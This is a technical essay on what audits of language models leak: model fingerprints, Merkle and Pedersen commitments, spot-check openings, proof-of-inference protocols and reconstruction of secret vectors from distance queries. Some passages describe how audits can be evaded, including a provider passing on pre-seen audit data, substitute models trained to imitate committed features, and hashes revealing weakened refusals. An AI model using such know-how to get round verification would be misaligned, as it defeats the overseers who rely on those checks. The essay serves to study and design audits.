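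A published audit differs from these attacks in that the auditor, not the attacker, chooses the statistics. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) stresses that many different databases may fit the same statistics. For example, if an auditor publishes 50 averages of 5,000 logits, infinitely many sets of logits fit them. There is no general rule for how many statistics are too many. *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (2026) lists as an open problem how accurately one can reconstruct a vector of real numbers from approximate answers to queries chosen in advance.

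Cohen and colleagues point out that preventing reconstruction isn't enough to ensure privacy. If an auditor computed every statistic from a random half of her prompts, nobody could reconstruct the other half, but the statistics might still reveal everything about the half she used.

All these attacks recover answers, not weights. They rely on the published statistics being sums of the answers. Most weights affect an answer only after several layers of nonlinear arithmetic, so an attacker can't put them directly into the linear program.

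The risk to the weights therefore depends on which answers the attacker reconstructs. She can calculate the last layer from 5,000 complete logit vectors, but 5,000 refusals give her at most 5,000 bits of information. Reconstruction reveals more than the public could learn by querying the model if the auditor had better access, kept her prompts secret, or tested a model that is no longer available.

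### One-word answers that identify a model

Some fingerprints use statistics too coarse to contain much about the weights. Bruckner's, for example, uses counts of one-word answers. He sent ten requests in four languages to 165 models through OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers. He repeated each request 30 times, or 15 for expensive models. The study took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.

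Models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. When Bruckner asked for a number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered 47 and Llama 3.3 usually answered 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. He compares two models by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* of their answers, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. The median divergence was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. The divergence was 0.141 between the proprietary endpoint and the Qwen model he couldn't tell it apart from.

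Bruckner verifies a model by checking that the divergence is below a threshold. With all 40 combinations of request and language, he could set the threshold so that the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, this *equal error rate* was 10.6%.

The counts also contain some information about ancestry. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. But further training can hide a model's origin. A model that Nvidia derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

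Bruckner writes that his method reveals nothing about a model's internals beyond its public behaviour. This output claim holds here because any OpenRouter customer can send the same requests. The 1,200 answers also carry little information, at most about 20,000 bits even if each could be any of 100,000 words, and probably far less.

### Averages that keep a model's identity

*DistDNA* lets us compare averages directly with the data behind them. It sends a model 20 prompts, collects four answers to each, and uses a separate language model to turn every answer into a vector of 768 numbers. One version of the fingerprint keeps all 80 vectors (61,440 numbers), while the other keeps only the average vector for each prompt (15,360 numbers).

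The test covered 115 models under 36 combinations of two sampling settings. *Temperature* determines how often a service picks less likely tokens, and *top-p* excludes the least likely ones. The method had no access to the tested model's settings. Choosing the nearest stored fingerprint identified the right model 81.3% of the time with all the vectors and 80.4% with the averages. A trained classifier raised these figures to 89.9% and 89.4%.

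Averaging therefore removed three-quarters of the numbers but little of the information that identifies the model. Compressing the averages to 512 numbers had little further effect on the nearest-fingerprint method, which still identified 80.3% of the models. The full set of vectors helps mainly when two models have similar averages but different spreads. In a test where the averages were equal, using the full set raised the share of correct results from 58.3% to 91.6%.

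These figures apply to models already in the collection. With a simple distance threshold, the method matched 83.5% of models outside the collection to a model in it. A trained filter reduced this to 52.2%.

### Fingerprints that reveal how a provider runs its model

Some fingerprints also reveal a model's settings. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) ask a model to write a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun". They convert the sequence to zeros and ones, calculate 57 statistics from it, including 31 from a standard set of tests for random-number generators, and give the statistics to a classifier.

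The test covered 237 configurations of 25 open models, which differed in temperature, *system prompt* (instructions that the provider adds to every conversation) and *quantisation* (storing the weights at lower precision). A few also had their safety refusals removed. The classifier picked the exact configuration 60% of the time with eight queries, 77% with 32 and 83% with 64.

Most of the classifier's errors concerned the configuration rather than the base model. Its error rate, as a percentage of the rate expected from random guessing, was 1% for the base model, 5% for the temperature, 19% for the quantisation and 25% for the system prompt. A system prompt that encouraged harmful answers was easier to recognise than prompts that gave the model a conservative or liberal persona. The method can show that a provider uses one of several system prompts the auditor has already tested, but this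 does not show that it can read an unknown prompt.

Richardeau and colleagues also found unfamiliar configurations hard to detect. They left 10% of the configurations out of training, and the classifier flagged 41% of the samples from these as unfamiliar. But only 23% of all the samples it flagged came from the left-out configurations.

A series of fingerprints can reveal when a provider changes something. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, which sends a service 800 requests every few hours and records the first token of each answer. It turns the tokens into vectors and measures the distance between the new set and an earlier one. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, it pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often the random halves are at least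 as far apart as the original sets.

In controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, the version, the software that runs the model, the quantisation or the temperature. Stability Monitor detected every change and raised no false alarms. It detected each change at the next fingerprint, except for a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints to detect. Leshin and colleagues could also identify which of several providers of the same model had produced a fingerprint, because each provider's fingerprints were closest to its own earlier ones.

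In December 2025 the system also flagged a change at the provider Parasail. The statistics didn't show what had changed, but Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

### What each statistic discloses

A fingerprint can disclose four kinds of information: weight values, the architecture (such as the hidden dimension), the model's identity or ancestry, and details of how the provider runs it. Ancestry can go back to before training. *SeedPrints* finds that the random numbers used to initialise a model's weights give it characteristic biases, which persist and can serve as a fingerprint. Recognising these biases links a model to its initialisation but doesn't reveal its trained weights.

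In the table, "none shown" means that the cited work doesn't demonstrate such a leak. A leak may still exist, because these studies measured how well their statistics identify models and didn't measure what those statistics reveal about weights.

| Published statistic | Weights | Architecture | Identity or ancestry | Deployment details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of complete logits | Last layer, up to **G** | Hidden dimension | Yes, through the subspace | Possible signs of a changed system prompt |
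| One average of complete logits | One vector in the column space of **W** | Not on its own | Yes, if the reader knows the candidate's last layer | Possible signs of a changed system prompt |
| Counts of one-word answers (Bruckner) | None shown | None shown | Model, and less reliably its family | Differences between providers |
| Average answer vectors (*DistDNA*) | None shown | None shown | Exact model, if it is in the collection | Vectors change with temperature and top-p |
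| Statistics of random sequences (Richardeau and colleagues) | None shown | None shown | Base model, if it is in the collection | Temperature, quantisation and system prompt, from a known list |
| First tokens over time (Leshin and colleagues) | None shown | None shown | Changes of family or version | Changes of software, quantisation or temperature, and the provider's identity |

An auditor who wants to protect the weights can therefore choose coarse statistics, but these may still reveal how a provider runs its service. This is why *DistDNA* recommends protecting stored fingerprints as well as query sets. Deleting the raw answers isn't enough, because the summary alone can be compared with fingerprints of known models.

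## What a Merkle root hides and what it does not

If an auditor publishes only a summary, her readers can't check it. If she also publishes a Merkle root of the vectors, she can later prove that she hasn't changed them. The commitment claim, that this root reveals nothing about the vectors, is true only if she builds the tree in a particular way.

### A tree with four leaves

Suppose the auditor has four vectors, **v**₁ to **v**₄, one for each prompt. She first encodes each vector as a string of bytes. The encoding has to fix the order of the entries and the number format, because a hash function treats "0.5" and "0.50" as different inputs.

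She then applies a hash function H such as SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes that look random. *PrivaDE* (2025), a proposal for privacy in data marketplaces, gives a typical construction. If ‖ means joining two strings together, the hashes of the four leaves are

L₁ = H(leaf ‖ 1 ‖ **v**₁), L₂ = H(leaf ‖ 2 ‖ **v**₂), L₃ = H(leaf ‖ 3 ‖ **v**₃), L₄ = H(leaf ‖ 4 ‖ **v**₄)

She hashes these in pairs, and then hashes the two results to get the root R:

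N₁₂ = H(node ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂), N₃₄ = H(node ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)

R = H(node ‖ N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)

The labels "leaf" and "node" stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a vector. The position numbers give two equal vectors different leaf hashes. She publishes only R.

To open leaf 3, she discloses **v**₃, L₄ and N₁₂. The checker computes L₃ from the vector, then N₃₄ from L₃ and L₄, then the root from N₁₂ and N₃₄, and compares the result with R. Openings stay short in larger trees because each level adds only one hash. With 5,000 vectors, an opening contains 13 hashes, or 416 bytes, in addition to the vector.

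The checker now also has L₄ and N₁₂, which depend on the three vectors that the auditor did not open. What she can learn about those vectors depends on whether the commitment is hiding.

### Binding and hiding

Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, writes a commitment as c = Commit(m; r), where m is the message and r is a random string. The committer opens it by revealing m and r, and anyone can then recompute c.

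The scheme is binding if no efficient algorithm can find two different messages m₀ and m₁, with random strings r₀ and r₁, such that

Commit(m₀; r₀) = Commit(m₁; r₁)

except with negligible probability. "Negligible" means that the probability falls faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the security parameter λ grows. Here λ is the length of the random string in bits.

Merkle trees need a version of this for single leaves, which Rotem and Segev call *position binding* in *Non-Malleable Vector Commitments via Local Equivocability*. It means that nobody can efficiently produce a root and two valid openings of the same leaf to different values, even if they built the root dishonestly.

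Cryptographers define hiding with a game. An observer chooses two messages, m₀ and m₁. The committer tosses a fair coin to pick one of them and sends the observer a commitment to it. The observer then guesses which message it contains. The scheme is hiding if, for every efficient observer,

Pr[correct guess] ≤ ½ + ν(λ)

where ν is negligible. Because the observer chooses the messages, a hiding commitment has to protect a message even from someone who has narrowed it down to two possibilities.

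A Merkle tree is binding because its hash function has *collision resistance*, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Suppose a dishonest auditor had two valid openings of leaf 3, with different vectors but the same root R. If the openings lead to different pairs (N₁₂, N₃₄), those pairs are a collision, because both hash to R. If the pairs are the same, the openings share N₃₄, so different pairs (L₃, L₄) would be a collision, because both hash to N₃₄. If those pairs are also the same, the two different vectors both hash to L₃, which is again a collision. The auditor must therefore have found a collision in every case.

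Collision resistance doesn't make a commitment hiding. If H is a collision-resistant hash function, then a function that returns H(x) followed by the first 16 bits of x is also collision-resistant, because any collision in it is also a collision in H. But it reveals 16 bits of every input. Todd (2017) points out in *Generalized Commitments*, an email to a mailing list for Bitcoin developers, that a commitment to a short message could simply be the message itself. He sees this as an advantage because programmers would notice that the commitment wasn't hiding anything.

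SHA-256 doesn't copy its input in this way, but the four-leaf tree is still weak because it is *deterministic*, meaning the same vectors always give the same root. In the hiding game, the observer can compute the commitments to m₀ and m₁ herself and see which one she received. This fails only if both messages have the same commitment, in which case the scheme isn't binding. So no deterministic commitment can be both binding and hiding.

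According to lecture notes from Stanford University, H(m) alone is not a commitment because m may be too predictable. Slides from TU Graz, an Austrian university, describe another deterministic scheme as hiding "only for unpredictable messages".

Many systems that use Merkle trees need only binding. A Merkle tree is a kind of vector commitment, a scheme that can open one entry at a time, and the definition of a vector commitment doesn't require secrecy (Protocol Labs Research, *On algebraic vector commitments*, 2022). *The Billion Dollar Merkle Tree* (Coratger, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2026) analyses a design that helps secure an estimated $4 billion in assets. It proves position binding and extractability. Extractability roughly means that anyone who publishes a usable root must know the data under it. In *VeriLLM* (2025), computers that jointly run a language model commit to its internal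 values, and the proofs cover binding and the unpredictability of later spot checks. A Merkle tree can therefore have a rigorous security proof and still not be hiding.

### Guessing what a leaf contains

Anyone who has an unsalted leaf hash can test guesses against it. If the leaf contains one 16-bit value, there are 65,536 possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in under a second.

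The root alone is harder to attack because a guess has to be right about every leaf at once. Four 16-bit leaves have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all. But once the auditor opens leaf 3, the checker has L₄ and can find the fourth value with at most 65,536 guesses. She also has N₁₂, which covers only 2³² possible pairs, so the same computer could find the first two values in about four seconds.

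Fingerprints often contain items with few possible values. An observer needs at most two guesses to find out whether the model refused a prompt. An auditor might also store the counts behind Bruckner's fingerprint, with one leaf for each prompt. If the model always answered a prompt with the same number between 1 and 100, an observer who knew the number of repetitions would need at most 100 guesses to find the counts.

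*MerkleSpeech* (2026), a system for proving where a speech recording came from, uses a leaf format that would not reliably hide an auditor's vectors. Each leaf hash covers a version label, an identifier for the recording, the position of a short piece of audio, a fingerprint of that piece and a hash of the settings. A signed manifest contains the identifier and the settings, so only the fingerprint is left to guess. This is harmless in MerkleSpeech, whose purpose is verification.

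Someone may be able to recover even a long vector without guessing it. A list of 32,000 logits at 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 1,024,000 possible values, which is too many to search. But the auditor got her list by sending a known prompt to a model, so anyone who can query the same model and get the same logits can recompute it.

Someone who doesn't know which model a service runs can test candidates against the service's root. If she suspects that it runs one of 1,000 open-weight models, she can download them, run the prompts on each and compare the resulting roots with the service's. This takes at most 1,000 trials. She has only about 10 bits of uncertainty about the vectors, however long they are.

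Such trials can take little compute. *TokenPrint* (2026), a fingerprint based on lists of likely tokens, needs only one forward pass (one run of the model over the text) per prompt and no random sampling. Testing 1,000 models on 100 prompts therefore takes 100,000 forward passes. An observer with a single leaf hash could test the same models with only that leaf's prompt, which takes 1,000 passes.

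She does need the prompts. The auditor can keep them secret, but the provider sees every prompt it answers, and anyone who checks an opened vector against the model needs the prompt for that vector.

Finding the right open-weight model reveals which model the provider chose but exposes no secret weights. Guessing what the leaves contain puts secret weights at risk only if the leaves are small and hold numbers that the observer couldn't get from the API. Suppose an auditor has complete logits from a secret model the size of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. She stores each logit as a 16-bit number in its own leaf and publishes all the leaf hashes. The answers to 4,096 prompts contain about 131 million logits, so recovering them all takes at most 8.6 trillion guesses, or 2.4 hours at a billion guesses per second. The observer could then calculate the last layer, up to **G** and rounding errors.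 If each leaf held a whole answer instead, the observer would have to guess 32,000 logits at once, which is infeasible.

| Content of an unsalted leaf | Guesses needed, given the leaf hash | What else the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refused | At most 2 | Nothing |
| One number from 1 to 100 | At most 100 | Nothing |
| One 16-bit value | At most 65,536 | Nothing |
| Logits from one of 1,000 open-weight models | At most 1,000 | The prompt, the models and matching arithmetic |
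| Logits that the public API also returns | 1 | The prompt, an account and matching arithmetic |
| Logits from a secret model that returns only text | Infeasible | |

### How rounding errors interfere

A guess has to match the committed vector in every bit, and two computers running the same model may not produce exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips and software add numbers in different orders, so the logits can differ slightly even when the weights are identical. Any difference produces an unrelated hash, so an observer may reject the right model.

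Honest checkers have the same problem. If a regulator repeats all the prompts and gets a different root, she can't tell whether the provider has changed the model or only changed the graphics chips. She needs an opening, which gives her the auditor's vector so she can check whether it is close to her own.

The auditor can round her vectors before hashing them, but this works only for short vectors. Suppose each entry differs by 0.00001 between two machines and she rounds to two decimal places. Each entry then has about a 0.1% chance of rounding differently. A vector of 100 entries would match completely about 90% of the time. A vector of 32,000 entries would have about 32 mismatches on average and would almost never match completely.

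Rankings have a similar weak point, since the list of most likely tokens is unstable near the cutoff. This is partly why *TokenPrint* records the top 100 tokens but uses only the top 20 by default.

An auditor who makes her vectors short and coarse enough for others to reproduce also makes them easier to guess. Rounding errors are unreliable protection in any case, because an observer may be able to use the same hardware and software as the auditor. If the vector is short, the observer can also try both roundings of any entry close to a rounding boundary.

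Xu and Sheng publish their fingerprint as a SimHash, a different kind of hash that tolerates small errors. It compares a vector with a set of random directions and keeps one bit for each, recording whether the vector points toward or away from it. Similar vectors get mostly the same bits, so readers can see how similar two models are. This helps identify models, but a commitment that reveals such similarities is not hiding.

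### A secret salt for each leaf

The auditor can prevent guessing by adding a secret random salt to each leaf. If s₃ is a random string of 256 bits, the third leaf hash becomes

L₃ = H(leaf ‖ 3 ‖ s₃ ‖ **v**₃)

An observer testing a guess of **v**₃ now has to guess s₃ as well. When the auditor opens leaf 3, she reveals s₃ but keeps the other salts secret.

Each leaf needs its own independent salt. If the whole tree shared one salt, opening leaf 3 would reveal it, and the checker could go back to guessing the content of L₄. The auditor can derive the salts from a single secret key with a pseudorandom function, so she only has to store the key. The commitment is then hiding only if that function is secure.

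The proof that salts work uses the *random-oracle model*, which treats H as a function chosen at random from all possible functions. Everyone can ask for its value at any input, but nobody can predict a value without asking. Unless the observer happens to ask about an input that contains the right salt, the leaf hash is just a random string to her and has no connection with the vector. Rotem proves that an observer who makes q queries wins the hiding game with a probability of at most

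½ + q/(2^λ − q)

where λ is the length of the salt in bits.

Chiesa and Fenzi (2024), in *zkSNARKs in the ROM with Unconditional UC-Security*, extend this to Merkle trees with salted leaves. They show that an algorithm can imitate the root without access to the vectors, and that an observer who makes t queries can tell the difference with an advantage of at most

l · (t + 2l − 1)/2^λ

where l is the number of leaves. For 8,192 leaves and 2⁸⁰ queries, about a trillion trillion, this is roughly 10⁻⁴⁹ with 256-bit salts and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ with 128-bit salts. With 64-bit salts the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

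Real hash functions are not random functions, and Rotem notes that there is no formal justification for assuming that a proof in this model carries over to them. Researchers have constructed schemes that are secure in the model but insecure with every real hash function. These schemes are contrived, however, and as of 2023 Rotem knew of no attack on a natural scheme with a proof in the model.

For the hash function, the Stanford notes recommend SHA-3 or a carefully padded version of SHA-2 instead of plain SHA-256. Someone who knows the SHA-256 hash of a secret input and the input's length can compute the hashes of certain longer inputs, which would be impossible with a random function.

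A system can also have a salt without using it. *Sable* includes a 256-bit salt in its proofs but reserves it for a future hiding mode. It sets the salt to zero in the proofs it reports, and because everyone knows that value, the salt does not prevent guessing.

### Pedersen commitments

Pedersen commitments achieve hiding without the random-oracle model. Rotem describes them using a *cyclic group*, a set of numbers that are all powers of one number g. The committer also needs a second number h from the group. To commit to x, she picks a random r and computes

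c = gʳ · hˣ

A toy version uses g = 2 and h = 3 and keeps only the remainder on division by 23 after every multiplication. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so r and x can be any whole numbers from 0 to 10. To commit to 4, the auditor might pick r = 6. She gets 2⁶ × 3⁴ = 5,184, which leaves a remainder of 9.

An observer who sees the 9 learns nothing about the 4. For example, r = 9 and x = 5 also give 9, because 2⁹ × 3⁵ = 124,416, which is 9 modulo 23. For every x from 0 to 10, exactly one r gives 9, and the auditor was equally likely to pick any r. The commitment therefore hides x even from an observer with unlimited computing power.

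The commitment is binding only because a second opening is hard to find. The two openings above give 2⁶ × 3⁴ = 2⁹ × 3⁵, so 3 = 2⁻³, which equals 2⁸ because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. Anyone who can open the commitment in two ways can therefore find the *discrete logarithm* of h, the power to which g must be raised to give h. Finding it is easy in the toy group, but no efficient method for ordinary computers is known for the very large groups used in practice.

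An auditor who knew this logarithm could open her commitments to any value. She should therefore obtain h by a public method that doesn't reveal the logarithm to anyone, such as hashing a well-known phrase into the group.

Rotem notes that no scheme can be both hiding and binding against someone with unlimited computing power. If a commitment fits several messages equally well, someone with enough computing power can find an opening for each. Pedersen's scheme prioritizes hiding. If somebody learns to compute discrete logarithms in 20 years, auditors could cheat with Pedersen commitments, but the old ones would still hide their contents.

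Multiplying Pedersen commitments to two numbers also gives a commitment to their sum, as the Stanford notes show. An auditor could commit to 100 scores separately, publish the average, and open only the product of the 100 commitments. Readers could then check the total, and so the average, without seeing any single score. The auditor could also use the commitments as the leaves of a Merkle tree, and the root would still hide the scores.

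### Public nonces

Some protocols add a random number called a *nonce*, which serves a different purpose from a secret salt. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, secure hardware signs a statement about which program it is running. The verifier chooses a new nonce for each request, and the hardware includes it in the signed statement. This stops anyone from passing off an old statement as a new one.

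A public nonce does not hide a vector. If the auditor publishes a nonce n and the hash H(n ‖ **v**), an observer can still put n in front of each guess and compute the hash. The nonce does prevent her from using a table of hashes prepared in advance. Rotem recommends adding a public string to all inputs for a similar reason, and calls this string a salt too.

The terminology is therefore unreliable. Todd advises anyone who needs privacy to add an "explicit nonce" rather than rely on the data being hard to guess. He must mean a secret nonce, because a random string protects guessable data only if the observer doesn't know the string.

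### What equal roots reveal

Unsalted roots also reveal when nothing has changed. Suppose an auditor repeats the same prompts every Monday and publishes the root each time. If two roots are equal, the vectors are equal too, barring a hash collision, and readers can infer that the provider probably hasn't changed the model or its settings. If the root stays the same for ten weeks and then changes, they learn roughly when something changed.

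A different root is less informative, because new hardware or random sampling could have caused it. But an opening can help locate the change. If the auditor opens leaf 3 every week and N₁₂ stays the same while L₄ changes, readers know that the answer to the fourth prompt changed and the answers to the first two did not.

Equal roots can also link two services. If a company that claims to have its own model produces the same long vector of logits as a known open-weight model, the roots will match, and no one has to open a leaf to see it. Commitments to the weights can link services in the same way. *Sable* hashes the weights once per model and input shape and uses that hash in every proof. Two proofs with the same hash therefore concern the same weights, and anyone could compute the hash of an open-weight model in advance.

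Using new salts for every root removes these links, because identical vectors then give unrelated hashes. With Pedersen commitments, the auditor can later show that a value hasn't changed without revealing it. She divides one commitment by the other, which cancels hˣ if both contain the same x and leaves g raised to the difference between the two random numbers. She then publishes that difference.

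### What the root adds to weight privacy

With secret salts or Pedersen commitments, a Merkle root hides the vectors until the auditor opens a leaf, under the assumptions behind each scheme. Publishing no root would hide them at least as well, but a root lets the auditor keep her vectors private and still be held accountable for them later.

A Merkle root shows that the auditor hasn't changed the vectors, but not that they came from the model. The timing of a commitment also matters. In one experiment in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a provider that saw the audit data before committing to a model could pass with over 99% accuracy on that data, while the same model scored below 30% on new data of the same kind.

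A root also doesn't change what the API reveals. Even if Bruckner had published only a perfectly hiding commitment to his answers, any customer could have repeated his queries and noticed the proprietary endpoint that answers like a Qwen model. A commitment to past answers can't stop an API from exposing the last layer through full token rankings, so the provider has to shorten the rankings, as Finlayson and colleagues recommend.

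Keeping the vectors secret matters most when the auditor has better access than the public. If she has thousands of complete logit vectors from a model whose customers see only text, publishing them would reveal the last layer. A salted root lets her commit to the vectors without disclosing them, but each one stays secret only until she opens it.

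## What openings and comparisons disclose

A salted Merkle root hides the auditor's vectors, but nobody can use it to check anything until she opens some leaves or proves something about them. From then on, the leakage depends on what she discloses.

### Spot checks of the auditor's vectors

Suppose an auditor has committed to 5,000 vectors and a checker suspects that she altered some of them. The checker picks 300 leaves at random, asks the auditor to open them, and reruns their prompts on the model. If the auditor altered 1% of the vectors, there is about a 5% chance that the sample includes none of the altered ones.

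If the vectors are complete logits from a model the size of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the 300 openings reveal 300 of the 4,096 dimensions of the last layer's output space. This isn't enough to calculate the layer. But if 30 checkers each pick their own 300 leaves, together they will see about 4,200 different vectors, and they could calculate the layer by pooling them. The auditor can prevent this by opening the same 300 leaves to everyone, provided that a public lottery chooses the leaves after she has published the root.

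### Opening a path through the network

A black-box fingerprint check reveals only the model's answers. A provider that wants to prove which model it ran may also have to reveal values from inside the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol in which the provider publicly commits to the model's weights after training, then commits to every neuron's activation for each request.

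The client then picks a random neuron in the output layer. The provider opens that neuron's value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections. The client recomputes the neuron's value and compares it with the committed one. In the earlier example, she would check that the committed value is 2 × 4 − 3 + 1 = 6. She then picks one of the neurons that feed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, until she reaches the input.

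The protocol's designers first considered checking single neurons at random. They found that two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. The average difference in activations between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B grew from about 0.013 in the first of 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. A path always includes the later layers, and it ends at the input, which the provider can't change without the client noticing.

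The designers compared their protocol with zkLLM, which produces a zero-knowledge proof of the model's whole computation. They timed both on the same computer with Llama-2-7B, but took zkLLM's proof size from the zkLLM paper.

| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's work | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, plus about 0.007 per Merkle opening |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
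| Client's work | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

The provider's part is tens of thousands of times faster, but the guarantee is weaker. The designers' formal argument covers only a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real activations. The designers also tried to forge activations for Llama-2-7B, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to accepting the forgeries. But if a provider changes a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, one path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching it. Protecting language models against arbitrary cheating remains an open problem.

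The designers state that the protocol is not zero-knowledge and reveals information about the model. Each proof contains 3.14 MB of activations before compression, the size of 192 vectors of 4,096 32-bit numbers, or 786,432 values. The client holds only a commitment to the weights, so the provider must also send the weights on the path, which roughly doubles the size of the proof. If every proof disclosed 786,432 new weights, about 8,900 proofs would disclose all 7 billion.

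These are the exact weights, including the order and scale of the neurons, which no number of queries can determine. The protocol treats the architecture as public, so the hidden dimension is public too.

More checking means more disclosure. After m random paths, the chance that the client has checked one particular neuron in a layer of N is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵐ

A verifier's chance of catching a provider that changed only one neuron in a layer equals the average share of the layer's neurons whose incoming weights she has seen. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, both reach 95% with about 12,300 paths.

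These disclosures don't matter for an open model like Llama, whose weights anyone can download. For closed models, the designers suggest that the provider keep the opened values secret and give a zero-knowledge proof that those values satisfy the equations. They expect this to be faster than zkLLM, because the proof would cover one path instead of the whole network, but they haven't built it. The commitment to the weights would also have to change, because they define it as deterministic, and a deterministic commitment can't be both binding and hiding.

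### Opening internal features

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* describes a protocol that discloses much less. The protocol uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that converts a model's internal vector into a long list of features, most of which are zero. Researchers use these features to study what a model is computing, because some correspond to recognisable things such as a fact or a grammatical pattern.

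The provider translates the internal vector at each text position, taken from one fixed layer, into features and keeps the 32 largest. Each leaf contains the index numbers and values of these features, along with the position, the model's name, the layer, hashes of the prompt and the answer, a nonce, and the provider's public key. The provider publishes the root with its answer before the verifier chooses which positions to open.

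One opening therefore shows the verifier which 32 features were strongest at that position and how strong they were. She compares them with reference values for 96 test prompts, measuring each difference in units of the variation that hardware and software normally cause. If the average difference exceeds a threshold, she rejects the session. For Qwen3-1.7B, the threshold was 1.509, the highest average difference in 112 honest runs.

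The main test covered 17 ways of substituting another model, including some in which the attacker retrained the substitute to imitate the real model's features. The verifier rejected all 17. The closest attempt scored 4.19, nearly three times the threshold. The verifier also rejected all 33 attacks in a longer list in the appendix. The largest model in the tests had 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for flagship models. Committing to the features added 18.5% to the running time for single requests and 2.1% when the provider processed 32 at once.

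The openings contain no weights, but they do contain information from inside the model. Each opening has 32 features, compared with hundreds of thousands of activations in a path proof. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the vectors it translates into features, so a verifier who has the autoencoder can estimate the internal vector from an opening. The estimate would be rough, because the provider opens only 32 features, while an average of 114 are active at a time in the autoencoder for the 9-billion-parameter model.

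The verifier also needs to know what the features mean, so the protocol relies on a published autoencoder. The owner of a closed model would have to publish one for her model. The autoencoder's input has the same length as the model's internal vector, so publishing it would disclose the hidden dimension before anyone opened a leaf.

APIs don't return activations or internal features, so an owner can't defend either protocol by pointing out that anyone could have queried the model.

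### Recovering a vector from distances

An owner may want to compare her secret fingerprint with other people's without opening it. She could run a service that accepts any vector and returns its distance from her fingerprint, but a stranger could then work out the fingerprint from those distances.

Suppose the secret vector is (3, 4) and the stranger submits (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The service returns 5, 8.06 and 6.71, whose squares are 25, 65 and 45. If the secret is (x, y), then

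x² + y² = 25

(x − 10)² + y² = 65

x² + (y − 10)² = 45

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 20x − 100 = −40, so x is 3. Subtracting the third from the first gives 20y − 100 = −20, so y is 4.

In K dimensions, the stranger needs K + 1 points that don't all lie in a space of fewer dimensions. In this example, three points on a line might not be enough. *DistDNA*'s averaged fingerprint has 15,360 numbers, so 15,361 exact distances would disclose it. Rounding the distances may not help much. If the service returned 5.0, 8.1 and 6.7, the same calculation would give (2.97, 4.01).

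The owner can make this harder by accepting only fingerprints she has measured herself from real models. The stranger's known points are then limited to models whose fingerprints the stranger can obtain. Distances to the 115 models in *DistDNA*'s test would leave 15,245 of the 15,360 dimensions undetermined.

The owner can also return only "match" or "no match", which discloses at most one bit per answer. A vector of 64 numbers at 16 bits each contains 1,024 bits, so a stranger with no other information needs at least 1,024 answers to determine it. If she can choose the threshold, she can come close to this minimum. She first asks whether the distance from her first point is below half of the largest possible value, then keeps halving the remaining range. Sixteen answers locate one distance to within 1/65,536 of the full range. She needs 65 distances, so 65 × 16 = 1,040 answers give her a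 close estimate of the vector.

Fixing the threshold doesn't prevent this if the stranger already has one vector that matches. She can move it in different directions and find where it stops matching. These points are all the same distance from the secret vector, and 65 suitable ones determine it. Limiting the number of comparisons is more effective, because an owner who answers ten yes-or-no questions reveals at most ten bits.

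The stranger recovers the fingerprint, not the weights, but the difference is small if the fingerprint is the space of logits that the last layer can produce. Suppose the owner keeps this space secret but returns the exact distance from it to any vector submitted. A stranger could then reconstruct the space by submitting vectors with one or two nonzero entries, which gives the last layer up to **G**. This would take about 131 million submissions for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, so a limit on comparisons would easily prevent it.

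### A hash that shows similarity

Anyone can compare two models using the SimHash that Xu and Sheng propose, without asking the models' owners. Each hash has 512 bits, one for each random direction. The share of bits that differ between two hashes is roughly the angle between the hashed vectors divided by 180 degrees. For example, if 128 of the 512 bits differ, the vectors are about 45 degrees apart.

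The hash is therefore designed to disclose a model's ancestry. Xu and Sheng used hashes to assign 76 modified models to six base families, all correctly. The underlying vectors also contain information about safety training. When somebody had modified a model to stop it refusing harmful requests, the cosine similarity between its vector and the original's fell to about 0.5, while unrelated models stayed below 0.1. A published hash could thus suggest that a provider had weakened a model's refusals.

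A reader can also estimate the secret vector from its hash if she knows the random directions, which all owners must share for their hashes to be comparable. She adds up the directions whose bit is 1 and subtracts those whose bit is 0. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, a 512-bit hash gives an estimate whose cosine similarity to the secret vector is about 0.27, while a random guess would typically be within 0.02 of zero. The estimate is poor, but its similarity exceeds the threshold of 0.2 that Xu and Sheng suggest for recognising a related model.

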